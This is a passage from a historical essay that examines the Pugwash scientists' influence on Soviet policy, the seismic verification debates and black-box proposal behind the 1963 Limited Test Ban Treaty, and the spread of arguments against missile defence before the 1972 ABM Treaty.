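The historian Gordon Barrett has studied the Chinese case most closely, including in *Between Pugwash and the Party-State* (2022), which covers the years from 1955 to 1960. The Chinese government clearly broke the rule that participants came as individuals by using its delegation to pursue state interests. These interests were hard to reconcile, because China was falling out with the Soviet Union, hoped to lead the non-aligned countries and was developing its own nuclear weapons. It therefore had little reason to let its scientists endorse a test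 ban. Even so, Barrett found that personal ties were possible, and his chapter in the 2020 volume describes lasting connections between China and Pugwash through the physicist Zhou Peiyuan and the British chemist Dorothy Hodgkin.

Czechoslovak scientists answered to both their own party and Moscow. Evangelista, drawing on the work of Doubravka Olšáková, writes that this control ruled out independent participation. Rubinson reads Olšáková's evidence as showing that scientists still had some freedom to act. Both could be right, because a scientist who can't contradict his government may still decide whom to befriend and which points to press. The national committees of the Eastern bloc formed a group at the Moscow conference in 1960, so the number of countries represented would overstate the number of independent opinions.

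### The charge that Pugwash served Soviet policy

Now that these files are open, a critic can make the charge much more strongly than Dodd did. The party chose the Soviet speakers, gave them their arguments and sent a KGB informant to listen. Gromyko valued the scientists because they could make Soviet proposals look like scientific findings. American and British participants could criticise their own governments and often did, whereas Soviet delegates had to defend theirs, so any statement that both sides would accept was likely to lean towards Moscow, even if no Western participant was communist or naive.

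Some people close to Pugwash saw the problem. The physicist Alvin Weinberg reminded Feld that at one conference the Russians had relentlessly insisted on their own wording. In 1967 the Cornell political scientist Steven Muller warned the American leaders that Pugwash would lose all its value if it became known only as a communist front. He suggested keeping the polemics in the plenary sessions and out of the working groups.

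The party also kept people out through its choice of delegates. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a paper for a history of science meeting in July 2026, examines letters that the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to the conferences in 1975 and 1982, criticising Soviet science diplomacy from the inside. He wrote the second letter for an anniversary meeting in Canada, but it did not reach the West until months after the meeting.

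Much of the charge is true, but Pugwash was not a front in the sense of an organisation that Moscow ran or paid for. Western scientists outnumbered Soviet ones on the Continuing Committee from its first meeting in December 1957. In 1964 the Soviet Academy contributed $3,000 in Western currency to the London office, plus a credit of 5,000 roubles, most of which the office could not spend. The American group sent $3,900, although it was nearly broke.

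Government control also gave Soviet scientists access to their leaders, as Evangelista's paradox of state strength would predict. At Lac Beauport, Szilard had suggested that ten to fifteen Americans and Soviets meet privately to discuss disarmament. Topchiev took the idea home and won the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear programme, and Efim Slavskii, the minister in charge of it. The three put it to Khrushchev in June 1958, and the party leadership agreed on 17 June. The meeting did not take place until December 1960 and was the first of the series later known as SADS. In Washington, by contrast, Rabinowitch tried in March 1960 to win support for Pugwash from Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, who told him that he was not at all sure the conferences were worth anything.

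This establishes little beyond access, the third link in the chain. Khrushchev's colleagues had agreed to host some visitors, which demanded little of them and suited their policy. Access also created a problem for Pugwash as a whole. Soviet delegates needed friendly public statements to justify their trips, but these made American officials less willing to listen. In 1967 Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, recognised that the Americans regarded one such text as "bacon" for the Soviets to bring home, and asked Rabinowitch to end the practice.

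Soviet hard-liners also attacked Pugwash, accusing it of serving Western imperialism, as Evangelista and colleagues point out. Attacks from both sides do not prove that the organisation was independent, because both sets of critics could have been wrong.

### The Japanese objection

Akira Kurosaki's study of Japan in the 2018 collection describes scientists who, like the Japanese public, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons because of what their country had suffered in 1945. At the Pugwash conferences of the 1960s, American and Soviet delegates started from deterrence, the idea that each side keeps nuclear weapons so that the other will not dare attack. The Japanese scientists objected but had little power to change the agenda. From 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union each held two seats on the Continuing Committee, while Japan and India shared one.

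It would be strange for the discussion to have ended up at deterrence if Moscow had controlled it. Official Soviet policy was complete disarmament, and the Japanese would have been natural allies in arguing for it. Topchiev had found deterrence repellent when he encountered it in Szilard's paper. Evangelista notes that Soviet participants did not accept its logic at first and that the Americans worked hard to persuade them. The Soviet government may also have warmed to deterrence for its own reasons as its missile force grew. Either way, the delegates' instructions in 1958 and 1959 did not determine what Soviet scientists would be willing to discuss a few years later.

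### What the files leave out

The directives record what the party wanted its delegates to say in formal sessions. Much of the useful talk was supposed to happen outside those sessions, and Lüscher found little evidence of it. A Soviet scientist who conceded a point over dinner had good reason to leave it out of his report to the party, so the files probably make the delegates look more obedient than they were. Western memoirs probably exaggerate their independence. Averaging the two accounts would not give a reliable picture, because nobody knows how large either bias is.

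Kraft and colleagues consider Soviet efforts to influence Western debates about peace and arms control well documented, but they find the effect on policy far from clear. Kraft and Sachse propose judging Pugwash partly by how long it has lasted, as a sign that governments found it useful. But its longevity doesn't show how the Soviet government used it, since that government would have had good reason to keep sending delegates whether it valued Pugwash as a source of ideas or as a platform for its own views.

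## The negotiating record of the 1963 test ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty comes first on both Millionshchikov's list and British Pugwash's. The diplomats who negotiated it left a long official record. In *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, Jacobson and Stein (1966) studied that record and interviewed most of the American scientists who took part. They name American, British and United Nations officials among their interviewees but nobody from the Soviet side, so much of what they write about Soviet motives is inference.

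From 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union negotiated over a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. Their hardest disagreement was over how to check for underground tests.

### Telling a bomb from an earthquake

A test in the open air scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far from the test site, and this debris proves that the explosion was nuclear. A test deep underground traps the debris, so only a tremor reaches distant observers, and earthquakes also produce tremors.

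Seismologists at the time relied mainly on the first movement of the ground to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so every station should record a push first. In an earthquake, two masses of rock slip past each other, and some stations record a push while others record a pull. A clear pull shows that the event was an earthquake. The lack of one doesn't show that it was an explosion, because the first movement of a weak signal can disappear into the ground's ordinary vibration. Stations can thus detect many events that nobody can identify without visiting the site and perhaps drilling for debris.

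Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones. American scientists estimated in 1962 that the Soviet Union had about 40 shallow earthquakes a year at least as strong as a 19-kiloton explosion in tuff, a soft volcanic rock, and about 170 at least as strong as a 2-kiloton explosion. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb released about 15.) Verifying a treaty that covers smaller tests therefore involves many more suspicious earthquakes.

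Suppose 20 events in a country remain unidentified after a year, and one of them was a secret test. A foreign government that may inspect three of them, chosen at random, has a 15 per cent chance of picking the test. With seven inspections the chance is 35 per cent. If 100 events remain unidentified, the chances fall to 3 and 7 per cent. Violators who need a series of tests run a much larger risk. If five of the 20 events were tests, three random inspections have about a 60 per cent chance of reaching at least one, and seven have about a 92 per cent chance.

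Satellites and spies could help inspectors decide where to look, so their choices would not be random. But inspectors could also go to the right place and find nothing. In 1963 the American scientists working on inspection methods told Congress that they could not estimate the chance of identifying a test, and that a careful violator would probably leave no proof. Seismology could therefore narrow the disagreement over inspections, but someone still had to decide how much risk of cheating was acceptable.

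### The Conference of Experts

Governments first tried to agree on the technical facts at the Conference of Experts in Geneva in July and August 1958. This was an official meeting, unconnected to Pugwash. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories led the Western panel, and Evgenii Fedorov led the Eastern one, which also included a Soviet diplomat.

Fedorov proposed a worldwide network of 100 to 110 seismic stations, known as control posts. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90 per cent of one-kiloton underground explosions. William Penney, a British weapons scientist, then presented a less sensitive system with about 170 posts on land and several on ships. The two panels accepted Penney's system on 11 August, after three informal meetings at which nobody kept a record. Fisk had tried desperately to find out whether Washington considered the risk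 acceptable, but never got an answer.

According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, the experts expected a sufficiently dense network to identify at least 90 per cent of five-kiloton disturbances and locate them to within about five miles. It would do much worse at one kiloton. The experts estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton explosions. They said an international body could send inspectors to suspicious sites, but did not say how many times.

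The experts had very little evidence for their estimates. Every estimate for underground explosions started from a single American test, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier shot of 1957. In October 1958 the United States set off two larger ones in Nevada, which led American scientists to conclude that they had overestimated the strength of Rainier's signal. They lowered its magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. The correction was within the margin of error, but it meant that far more earthquakes resembled a test of any given size. In January 1959 the American delegation reported that the number of unidentified events would be at least ten times the experts' estimate, or 200 to 1,000 a year.

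Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore and firmly opposed a test ban, asked other scientists to look for ways to cheat on one. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its seismic signal several hundred times. The physicist Hans Bethe had given a paper in Geneva arguing that such muffling was impossible, but he and the president's other science advisers quickly accepted Latter's theory. By September 1965, nobody had tested it with a nuclear explosion.

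More meetings of official scientists did not repair the agreement. Technical talks broke down in late 1959, a few weeks before Rotblat wrote to Topchiev offering Pugwash's help. At another official meeting in 1960, Soviet scientists took positions on seismic research that their diplomats then had to retract. By 1962 the Kennedy administration doubted that scientists could stay out of politics at such meetings, and it no longer wanted to hold them.

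The seismic evidence had meanwhile become more favourable to a ban. American scientists had based their estimates of Soviet earthquakes on records from 1932 and 1936. With newer data, they cut their estimate for earthquakes above magnitude 4 from about 600 a year to 170. In May 1962, stations around the world detected a French underground test in the Sahara, which suggested that distant stations were more useful than the experts had supposed in 1958. The United States could now ask for fewer inspections, but the Soviet Union had refused to allow any since November 1961.

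### The black boxes

Pugwash held two conferences in England in 1962, one at Cambridge in late August and one in London from 2 to 7 September. In *Pugwash 1962*, Dyson (1962) reported that everyone who attended both thought the smaller, less formal Cambridge conference was much more useful. However, the proposal that reached the negotiators came from the London conference.

Three Americans (David Inglis, Richard Leghorn and Alexander Rich) and three Soviet scientists (Lev Artsimovich, Yuri Riznichenko and Igor Tamm) signed a statement in favour of sealed, automatic seismic stations, which people soon called black boxes. The Soviet government disliked having foreigners run stations on its territory. Western scientists did not trust stations run entirely by Soviet staff, who could make a push look like a pull by swapping a few wires in a seismograph. A sealed automatic station might satisfy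 both sides. The six thought that with data from these stations an international commission would "need to request very few on-site inspections". They thus accepted that some would be needed, which went further than Soviet policy at the time.

It is not clear where the idea of unmanned stations came from. An official American offer had already included them in August 1961, but American officials believed that Soviet scientists had introduced the idea in London. Two of the Soviet signatories knew the official talks well, Tamm as a delegate to the Conference of Experts and the seismologist Riznichenko as a participant in the later technical meetings. Since the party habitually instructed its delegates, the Soviet government may have been using Pugwash to find out how Americans would react, rather than getting a new idea from it.

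Artsimovich, Riznichenko, Tamm and Leghorn had also been at Cambridge, according to the list of participants in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan 1963). Donald Brennan, an American strategist, wrote that it was hard to explain even a simple argument about inspection. Soviet delegates often objected that inspectors would reveal missile sites to American bombers. Brennan replied that if a treaty delayed inspectors' reports, mobile missiles could move before the reports got home. He tried this argument on a Soviet general, on Tamm and on the former head of the Soviet atomic energy committee, and none of them seemed to understand it. Artsimovich understood it on the second attempt and found it clever but unimportant. Brennan did not expect the conversation to affect the Geneva talks.

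The black-box proposal did affect the talks. In early November, hints came from Moscow, New York and Geneva that the Soviet government might adopt it. On 3 December the Soviet delegation proposed automatic stations to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, which was discussing a test ban in Geneva. A week later the delegation named three sites and agreed that foreigners could help to deliver and replace the equipment. But it maintained that the boxes would make inspections unnecessary, which the scientists in London had not said.

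Khrushchev dropped that condition in a letter to Kennedy on 19 December. He offered three automatic stations and two or three inspections a year in earthquake zones. Soviet crews would fly the inspectors in aircraft with screened windows, and the inspectors could not bring cameras. He wrote that English scientists had proposed the stations at the recent Pugwash meeting. None of the six signatories was English, but his letter shows that the proposal had reached the top of the Soviet government in little more than three months.

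President Kennedy welcomed Khrushchev's acceptance of inspections in principle in his reply of 28 December, which was released the following month (Kennedy 1963). Jacobson and Stein report that he also pointed out that the three Americans who had signed the statement were private citizens and that none was a seismologist. The two governments nevertheless took the boxes seriously. In talks that January they agreed on three sites in each country, and the Soviet Union supplied measurements of the background vibration at its sites. The Americans wanted ten stations on Soviet territory and later said that seven might be enough, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three.

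### How many inspections had the Americans offered?

The disagreement about inspections was more serious. Khrushchev wrote in the same letter that Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, had told the Soviet deputy foreign minister Vasilii Kuznetsov on 30 October that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Dean denied this, saying he had mentioned only eight to ten and had told Kuznetsov that two or three would not be enough.

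American officials had overlooked another conversation, a private meeting in Washington in late October between Fedorov and Jerome Wiesner, now Kennedy's science adviser. The two knew each other from Pugwash. Jacobson and Stein write that Wiesner urged the Soviet Union to return to its earlier position and accept a small number of inspections, and said he was confident that the United States could then lower its own figure. In the Soviet delegates' later version, Wiesner had said that a quota of two or three inspections would open the way to an agreement.

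Jacobson and Stein add that Wiesner did not mean to mislead Fedorov or to suggest that three or four inspections would be enough. They had interviewed Wiesner, who also read at least part of their manuscript, so this is probably his own account. Even by that account, Fedorov had good reason to think the Americans would accept three, because the "earlier position" to which Wiesner wanted Moscow to return was its July 1960 offer of three inspections a year. Fedorov might also have heard that some Americans at the Pugwash meetings thought the West would accept very few.

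| Date | Inspections a year in the Soviet Union: American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| April 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| May 1961 | 12 to 20, depending on the number of earthquakes | 3 |
| Early November 1962 | 8 to 10 | None |
| Late December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 to 3 |
| June 1963 | 7 | None |

Khrushchev gave his side to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited him in 1963. He said he had persuaded the Council of Ministers to agree to three inspections by telling it that they would secure a treaty. When the Americans asked for more, he said, he felt betrayed and could not go back for another concession, because his opponents at home and in China would say that the West would only raise its demands again. This account helped his bargaining position, but the American delegates in Geneva never denied the Soviet version of Wiesner's talks,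 though they flatly denied that of Dean's. Some American officials admitted that the Soviet Union might have honestly misunderstood.

A misunderstanding between two friends may therefore have damaged the negotiations. Wiesner was a government official and the conversation did not take place at Pugwash, but as in many informal contacts, the two men had different aims and nobody wrote down an agreed version. Wiesner was trying to get talks started and did not want to name a number, while Fedorov had to bring something definite back to Moscow.

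Blaming this conversation for the loss of a comprehensive ban would go too far. According to the *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* in Moscow, Western leaders told Khrushchev in spring 1963 that the gap between three inspections and seven should not be impossible to close, and that the gap over automatic stations was fairly narrow. But the two sides had not agreed on what an inspection would involve. The Americans wanted to search up to 500 square kilometres per inspection, with their own experts making up more than half of each team. Soviet delegates refused to discuss such details until the West accepted their number of inspections.

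Kennedy also faced opposition at home. Wiesner thought five inspections would be safe, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, was reportedly willing to accept six, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even seven would not deter cheating. In May 1963 Senator Joseph Clark estimated that at most 57 senators would vote for the treaty Kennedy was offering, which needed 67 votes. Wiesner later wondered whether the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban with any number of inspections.

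### A treaty without inspections

In June 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. On 2 July he announced in East Berlin that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Until then he had always insisted that a partial ban come with a halt to underground tests.

Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and for a few days the Western delegates tried to revive the comprehensive ban. They had brought an American seismologist, Frank Press, but when they asked for meetings with Soviet seismologists, they learned that all of them were out of town or busy. The three governments initialled a partial treaty on 25 July and signed it on 5 August. It allowed underground tests and created no international system for checking compliance, since each side could watch for the forbidden tests with its own equipment. This made the black boxes and the inspections unnecessary,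 and foreign scientists did not monitor tests from Soviet soil until 1986.

The history of the text also suggests that Pugwash had little influence on it. The negotiators worked from a draft that Britain and the United States had presented on 27 August 1962, a week before the London conference opened. Senator Albert Gore had suggested a partial ban in 1958, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered to stop atmospheric tests without inspections in September 1961. In May 1963, 34 senators backed a resolution for a ban on tests in the atmosphere and the oceans. Its main sponsor was Thomas Dodd, whose subcommittee had attacked Pugwash two years earlier.

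### What moved the governments

Khrushchev's letter is better evidence of Pugwash's influence than a tribute in a memoir, because he credited the conference during the negotiations. But he had a reason to credit it, since the British and American governments would find it harder to reject an idea he attributed to English scientists. He also praised the conference for the automatic stations, which the treaty did not use.

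Pugwash's early claims about its own influence are also weaker evidence than they look. In its July 1964 newsletter, Pugwash (1964) had "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to let each side keep a small nuclear force during disarmament. It also noted that the ideas at its conferences closely matched those at the Geneva talks. Scientists who discussed the Geneva agenda at their meetings would produce similar ideas whether or not anybody in Geneva listened to them. According to Brennan, Artsimovich had complained about such discussions on the first day at Cambridge, when he told the other participants that they weren't qualified to repeat the diplomats' work.

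The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a better explanation for the change in Soviet behaviour. The black-box statement had been public since September, but the first signs that Moscow would take it up appeared only after the crisis. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the leaders' letters shows that on 28 October Kennedy proposed giving priority to a test ban as the two countries stepped back from danger. Jacobson and Stein report that most analysts considered the crisis an important reason for the later change in Soviet policy, and perhaps the most important. A proposal can take two months to pass through a bureaucracy, so the timing doesn't rule out an effect from Pugwash alone. It seems more likely that the crisis made Khrushchev want an agreement and the scientists had given him a proposal to offer.

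Fallout helps explain which tests the governments banned. They set off more nuclear explosions in 1962 than in any earlier year, and fallout reached its highest level. Some scientists warned that children might need protection from radioactive iodine in milk. That November the United Nations General Assembly condemned all nuclear tests by 75 votes to none, with the nuclear powers among the abstainers. A partial ban answered most of this protest. The two largest powers also gave up less by accepting it than they would have a few years earlier, because both had just finished long series of tests and had less to learn from more explosions in the air.

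Some Pugwash scientists had helped start the argument about fallout, but protest was worldwide by 1962, so the effect of one private conference is hard to isolate.

Khrushchev had other reasons to accept a partial ban. He wanted better relations with the West, and his quarrel with China had become so bad that the Soviet party published its grievances the day before the Moscow talks opened. A partial ban also kept inspectors out, and he said in Berlin that the Soviet Union would never open its doors to NATO spies.

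Of the five links in the chain, the black-box proposal has good evidence for contact, access to leaders and a changed decision, if that decision is taken to be the Soviet negotiating position of December 1962. It is less certain that the proposal changed anybody's mind, because the idea may have been Soviet to begin with. The case that it led to the treaty is weak. The governments left underground tests out of the treaty, and fallout, the Cuban crisis and Khrushchev's own aims gave them enough reason to sign in 1963 even if the six scientists had never met.

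## Participants' accounts of how the case against missile defence reached Soviet scientists

In the test-ban talks, Pugwash scientists offered governments a piece of equipment. On missile defence, American scientists had the harder task of persuading their Soviet colleagues that protecting cities from missiles could make nuclear war more likely. In Adler's theory, this idea began among American experts and spread to Moscow. Several participants later described how it spread, and papers from the time provide a check on some of their memories.

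### How a defence could make both sides less safe

Murray Gell-Mann, an American physicist who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on elementary particles, studied missile defences in the early 1960s during a summer of classified research at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. In *Woods Hole; working on classified problems*, recorded in October 1997, he said he opposed defending cities because an attacker had too many ways to defeat the defences for them ever to seriously protect the population. He also said they could frighten the other side into building more missiles and tempt a government to strike first.

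Suppose a country has 100 warheads and its rival builds a defence that stops half of them, so only 50 get through. If the attacker builds another 100, half of the 200 get through, which does as much damage as before the defence was built. If the defence instead consists of 50 interceptors that each stop one warhead, the attacker needs only 50 more. Either way, both countries have spent a great deal of money and neither is safer. The defence has damaged arms-race stability, the absence of an incentive to build more weapons. This reasoning assumes that a warhead costs less than the defence needed to stop it, which the American critics firmly believed.

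A defence can also damage crisis stability, the absence of an incentive to strike first. Suppose each country has 200 warheads and a defence that can stop 40. If one country fires all its warheads at the other's cities, 160 still get through. But if it first strikes the other's missile bases and leaves only 40 warheads intact, its defence can stop the entire retaliation. Each government would know that it might survive a war only if it struck first.

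Gell-Mann's argument held even though no real defence would work this neatly, because a military planner who feared that the other side's defence might work would order more missiles anyway. The argument applied to defending cities, but Gell-Mann thought defending missile bases was stabilising, since it would help a country's missiles survive an attack.

He also recalled that secrecy limited the Woods Hole report's influence even in Washington. American scientists had not yet won the argument in the United States when they took it abroad.

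### Why it sounded strange

In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Jack Ruina, 1986* (1986), Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who ran the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency in the early 1960s, gave the Battle of Britain as an example of how well defences had worked. A defence that shoots down one bomber in ten on every raid destroys about two-thirds of the force over ten raids. But a nuclear missile makes only one trip, so a defence that lets nine out of ten through has failed completely.

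Soviet engineers had also invested in missile defence. They intercepted a ballistic missile in 1961, well before the Americans did, and then began building a defence around Moscow. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev worked on the issue in the foreign ministry. According to Timerbaev (2023), in *On Libya Antimissile defense*, the leadership simply held that defence was good and offence was evil. Aleksandr Shchukin, a radio engineer and one of the chief theorists of the Soviet system, called Timerbaev to the Kremlin several times in the mid-1960s to ask, with some sarcasm, how anyone could forbid defence.

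Soviet scientists also had a more practical objection. The United States had far more long-range missiles in 1964, so a ban on defences alone would have left the Soviet Union undefended against a larger force.

### From "completely crazy" to "not so crazy"

The Americans made their case partly in the small private meetings that became SADS. Szilard had suggested private talks in 1958, but Kubbig (1998), in *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg*, traces the proposal for a standing US-Soviet study group to the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow. But the paper people remember came up at a full Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964.

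Gell-Mann wrote the paper with Ruina and the economist Carl Kaysen, who had just left his post as deputy national security adviser at the White House. They proposed that neither country defend its cities against missiles, and they showed the paper to the Soviet delegation first, as a courtesy. In *Meeting Millionshchikov*, also recorded in 1997, Gell-Mann describes a breakfast the next morning at which nobody spoke until they had finished their coffee. Then Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet delegation, reminded them of Niels Bohr's remark that a theory in physics now had to be crazy to be correct. He said their paper amply met that requirement because it was "completely crazy". He told them that people in Moscow recognised him and asked what Soviet science could do to protect them from American missiles. The Americans tried not to laugh too loudly when he added that a Soviet government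 that refused to defend its people would not get a single vote at the next election.

That summer Gell-Mann went to a physics conference at Dubna, near Moscow. He was working alone in the cafeteria when he noticed Millionshchikov, who had no obvious reason to be there, going from table to table looking for someone. Gell-Mann recalls in *Millionshchikov's message to me* that Millionshchikov sat down, asked whether he remembered the paper and what the Soviet delegation had thought of it, said, "Well, it's not so crazy," and then left. Gell-Mann concluded that Millionshchikov had made the trip only to tell him this.

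This story has only one witness, who told it 33 years later. Millionshchikov's remark that the idea was not so crazy also falls well short of agreement. He may only have meant that people in Moscow were now willing to discuss it.

Rotblat remembered a slower change. In interviews with the Canadian sociologist Metta Spencer in July 1994, published as *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994* (Spencer 1994), he said that Millionshchikov listened in India but did not seem convinced. When they met again in Venice, Millionshchikov asked for more detail about how defences would affect the arms race. Rotblat thought Millionshchikov was arguing the Soviet side at Pugwash but had put the American case to officials and generals in Moscow, and wanted better answers to their objections. A little later, according to Rotblat, Millionshchikov accepted the American position completely.

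The two accounts could both be true. Millionshchikov may have begun to doubt in 1964 and still defended the official line in Venice in spring 1965. But Rotblat's dates are unreliable. He placed the India meeting in 1965 and Millionshchikov's death in 1982, nine years too late. Gell-Mann, in *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, likewise dated the 1967 summit between President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, to 1965.

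In a third version, from British Pugwash, Millionshchikov later recorded that he had privately accepted the case against missile defence at a Pugwash meeting in 1964, but did not oppose missile defences publicly until the 1969 conference in Sochi. His own account would be the best evidence, but British Pugwash does not identify the document. Dubna was not a Pugwash meeting, so this may not be the change of mind that Gell-Mann remembered.

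Evangelista, who interviewed Ruina and Doty, puts more weight on the informal meetings between the conferences. He thinks these gave the Americans enough time with the same people to persuade them. That seems plausible, because one breakfast had not been enough. Gell-Mann adds that Kaysen, Doty and George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, also discussed a ban with fairly senior officials.

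### What the Soviet scientists said in 1967

Doty led the American side of SADS. He and six other Americans, including Ruina, Wiesner and Kissinger, met ten Soviet participants in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. The confidential American record from the time, the National Security Archive's *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, fits poorly with the story that the Soviets were converted to the case against missile defence.

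Millionshchikov recalled that the Soviet side had opposed Ruina's 1964 proposal and had not even thought it necessary to analyse it. He said they could not have justified a ban on defences alone to their own public, or even to themselves, because they remembered the destruction of the Second World War too vividly. He said he was very satisfied that his American colleagues had now shifted their position. Vladimir Khvostov, a historian who had advised the foreign ministry, also thought the American position was very different from what he had heard in Udaipur. Shchukin called it new, interesting and hopeful.

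In a memorandum they brought to the meeting, the Americans acknowledged that they had previously proposed banning defences, while the Soviet side preferred to limit offence and defence together. They now agreed that limiting both together was the practical problem to discuss. The US government had also decided that year to build a limited, or "thin", defence against China. Ruina said that Soviet policy had a lot to do with that decision, since American opponents of missile defence found it hard to argue that the United States should do without one while the Soviet Union built its own.

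This gave the Americans a real example of the arms race they had predicted. Shchukin asked whether they were saying that Soviet defences had led the United States to put several warheads on one missile. George Rathjens, a weapons analyst, said yes, and admitted that the United States might be overreacting. But the session was also partly a way of carrying an official message. The National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) show that US officials had briefed the group on 5 December and suggested that it could properly give this explanation. They also hoped the visit would bring the Soviet government into formal talks. Foy Kohler of the State Department wanted the group to avoid any formal link with the American embassy, and advised it to find an interpreter elsewhere.

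The Soviet participants had good objections. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, thought that designers would make missiles more accurate and reliable whether or not the other side had a defence, though he conceded that a defence could affect how many missiles a country built. In response to talk of thin defences, Shchukin said that a defence too weak to affect the balance would be a cobweb and would protect nobody.

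Wiesner's best answer was that a defence matters more as arsenals shrink. Doty counted about 2,200 American missiles and bombers. A defence that stopped 40 warheads would hardly weaken an attack by a force that size, but it would stop 40 per cent of an attack by 100 missiles. Soviet diplomats had been proposing that each side keep a small force like this, or "umbrella", during disarmament. Doty asked whether missile defences would make any small umbrella too unreliable, and so prevent the reductions that Moscow said it wanted. Wiesner granted that if both sides agreed to give up all their missiles, a defence might be useful against a side that had secretly kept a few.

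By the end, the two groups had agreed on a list of questions for further study, including whether they could find acceptable limits on ABMs and whether each country could keep only the forces it needed to retaliate. By Millionshchikov's account, the Soviet side had not thought such a proposal worth analysing in 1964. He now wanted to discuss how to keep defences thin, which is some evidence of a change, though not of agreement that defending cities was wrong.

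Millionshchikov may also have been careful about what he said in front of the nine observers at the back of the room. According to the National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow*, they included a first deputy defence minister, a colonel general from the General Staff, a deputy chairman of the commission that oversaw the arms industry and a KGB colonel. Millionshchikov told the Americans that if he recommended their questions to a Soviet leader, the leader would examine him like a student, and he did not want to face questions he could not answer. This fits Rotblat's picture of a man collecting arguments to use at home, but it would fit about as well if he was politely declining to do anything.

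### How much the testimony can support

The evidence for Lev Artsimovich, who headed Soviet research on fusion power, is weaker. The physicist Frank von Hippel wrote in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that Artsimovich and Millionshchikov heard the American arguments in 1964 and later helped to persuade their government. Von Hippel seems to have relied on a 1984 footnote by Raymond Garthoff, a former State Department official who had helped to brief the Americans before the Moscow meeting. Rotblat said "Very much so" when Spencer asked him whether Artsimovich had helped to turn the government against missile defences, but he went on to praise Artsimovich's independence and described no conversation about missile defences. The record of the 1967 meeting does not show Artsimovich opposing them either. His most pointed remark about them was that the Soviets did not distinguish between thin and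 thick defences, and that perhaps the people who had invented the distinction should have thought about it more.

Evangelista reports that at another conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits on ABMs while a military official in the same delegation argued against them. This is better evidence that Soviet scientists had accepted the idea, because the scientist had little to gain by contradicting a colleague.

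Artsimovich and Millionshchikov both died in 1973, before historians began to interview participants. Most of the surviving witnesses were Americans who had done the persuading and were proud of the treaty that followed. Soviet recordings of the Moscow meetings may exist. The American physicist Richard Garwin, who attended SADS meetings there, told Spencer (*How They Ended an Arms Race*, 2025) that the Soviet participants sometimes left the Americans alone in the room. The Soviet physicist Evgenii Velikhov assured the Americans that nobody would miss a word, which Garwin took to mean that the room had microphones.

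Bernd Kubbig, a German political scientist, drew on sources that nobody had systematically examined before. He published his findings in *Communicators in the Cold War* (Kubbig 1996) and then in the 1998 article. He concludes that the Soviet Union adopted the American scientists' approach to arms control, and that the Americans brought about a "radical change" in the Soviet leadership's position on ABMs. He also thinks that Pugwash and the study group did much to lay the foundations for the 1972 treaties, though he sees limits to Pugwash as a forum.

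The 1967 record supports the first of these conclusions better than the second. The Soviet participants were willing to discuss which forces each side needed to retaliate, which was the Americans' long-standing approach. But they thought the Americans had moved closer to the Soviet position on ABMs. The geochemist Aleksandr Vinogradov even complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. He was presumably discounting the partial test ban, since he named the complete test ban as one of the failures.

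American officials were making the same proposal to Moscow at about the time Millionshchikov heard it from the scientists. On 16 January 1964, the month of the Udaipur conference, William Foster, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, quoted in Nazarkin's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), Foster proposed that both countries give up building a major ABM system, which he thought would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion.

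Timerbaev's superior at the foreign ministry, Kirill Novikov, asked him to collect such approaches, and by late 1965 or early 1966 he had a substantial file. It covered Foster's lunch, an appeal to a deputy foreign minister and conversations with well-known Soviet scholars in Pugwash. Timerbaev does not rank these approaches. He remembers Novikov as already convinced that an effective defence was almost impossible and would only provoke the other side into building more missiles, but he does not explain where Novikov got this view.

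Evangelista acknowledges that other Soviet critics worked out the case against missile defence from their own reflection and from American publications, though he thinks they were unusually independent. Andrei Sakharov came to oppose missile defences in the later 1960s without attending any of these meetings. In Ruth Adams's *Reflections 1957-2003*, Spencer, who had read Sakharov's memoirs, told Adams, a long-time American Pugwashite, that Sakharov hardly seemed to know he had allies in Artsimovich and Millionshchikov.

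## Whether the scientists changed the Soviet decision on the ABM Treaty

Mikhail Millionshchikov and his colleagues could advise the Soviet leadership on missile defence, but a small group around Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader, and Aleksei Kosygin, the premier, made the decision. In 1967 Kosygin was still defending ABMs to foreign leaders. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that barred both superpowers from using ABMs to defend their whole territory. Historians can date the change fairly closely but have much less evidence of what caused it.

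### From Glassboro to the treaty

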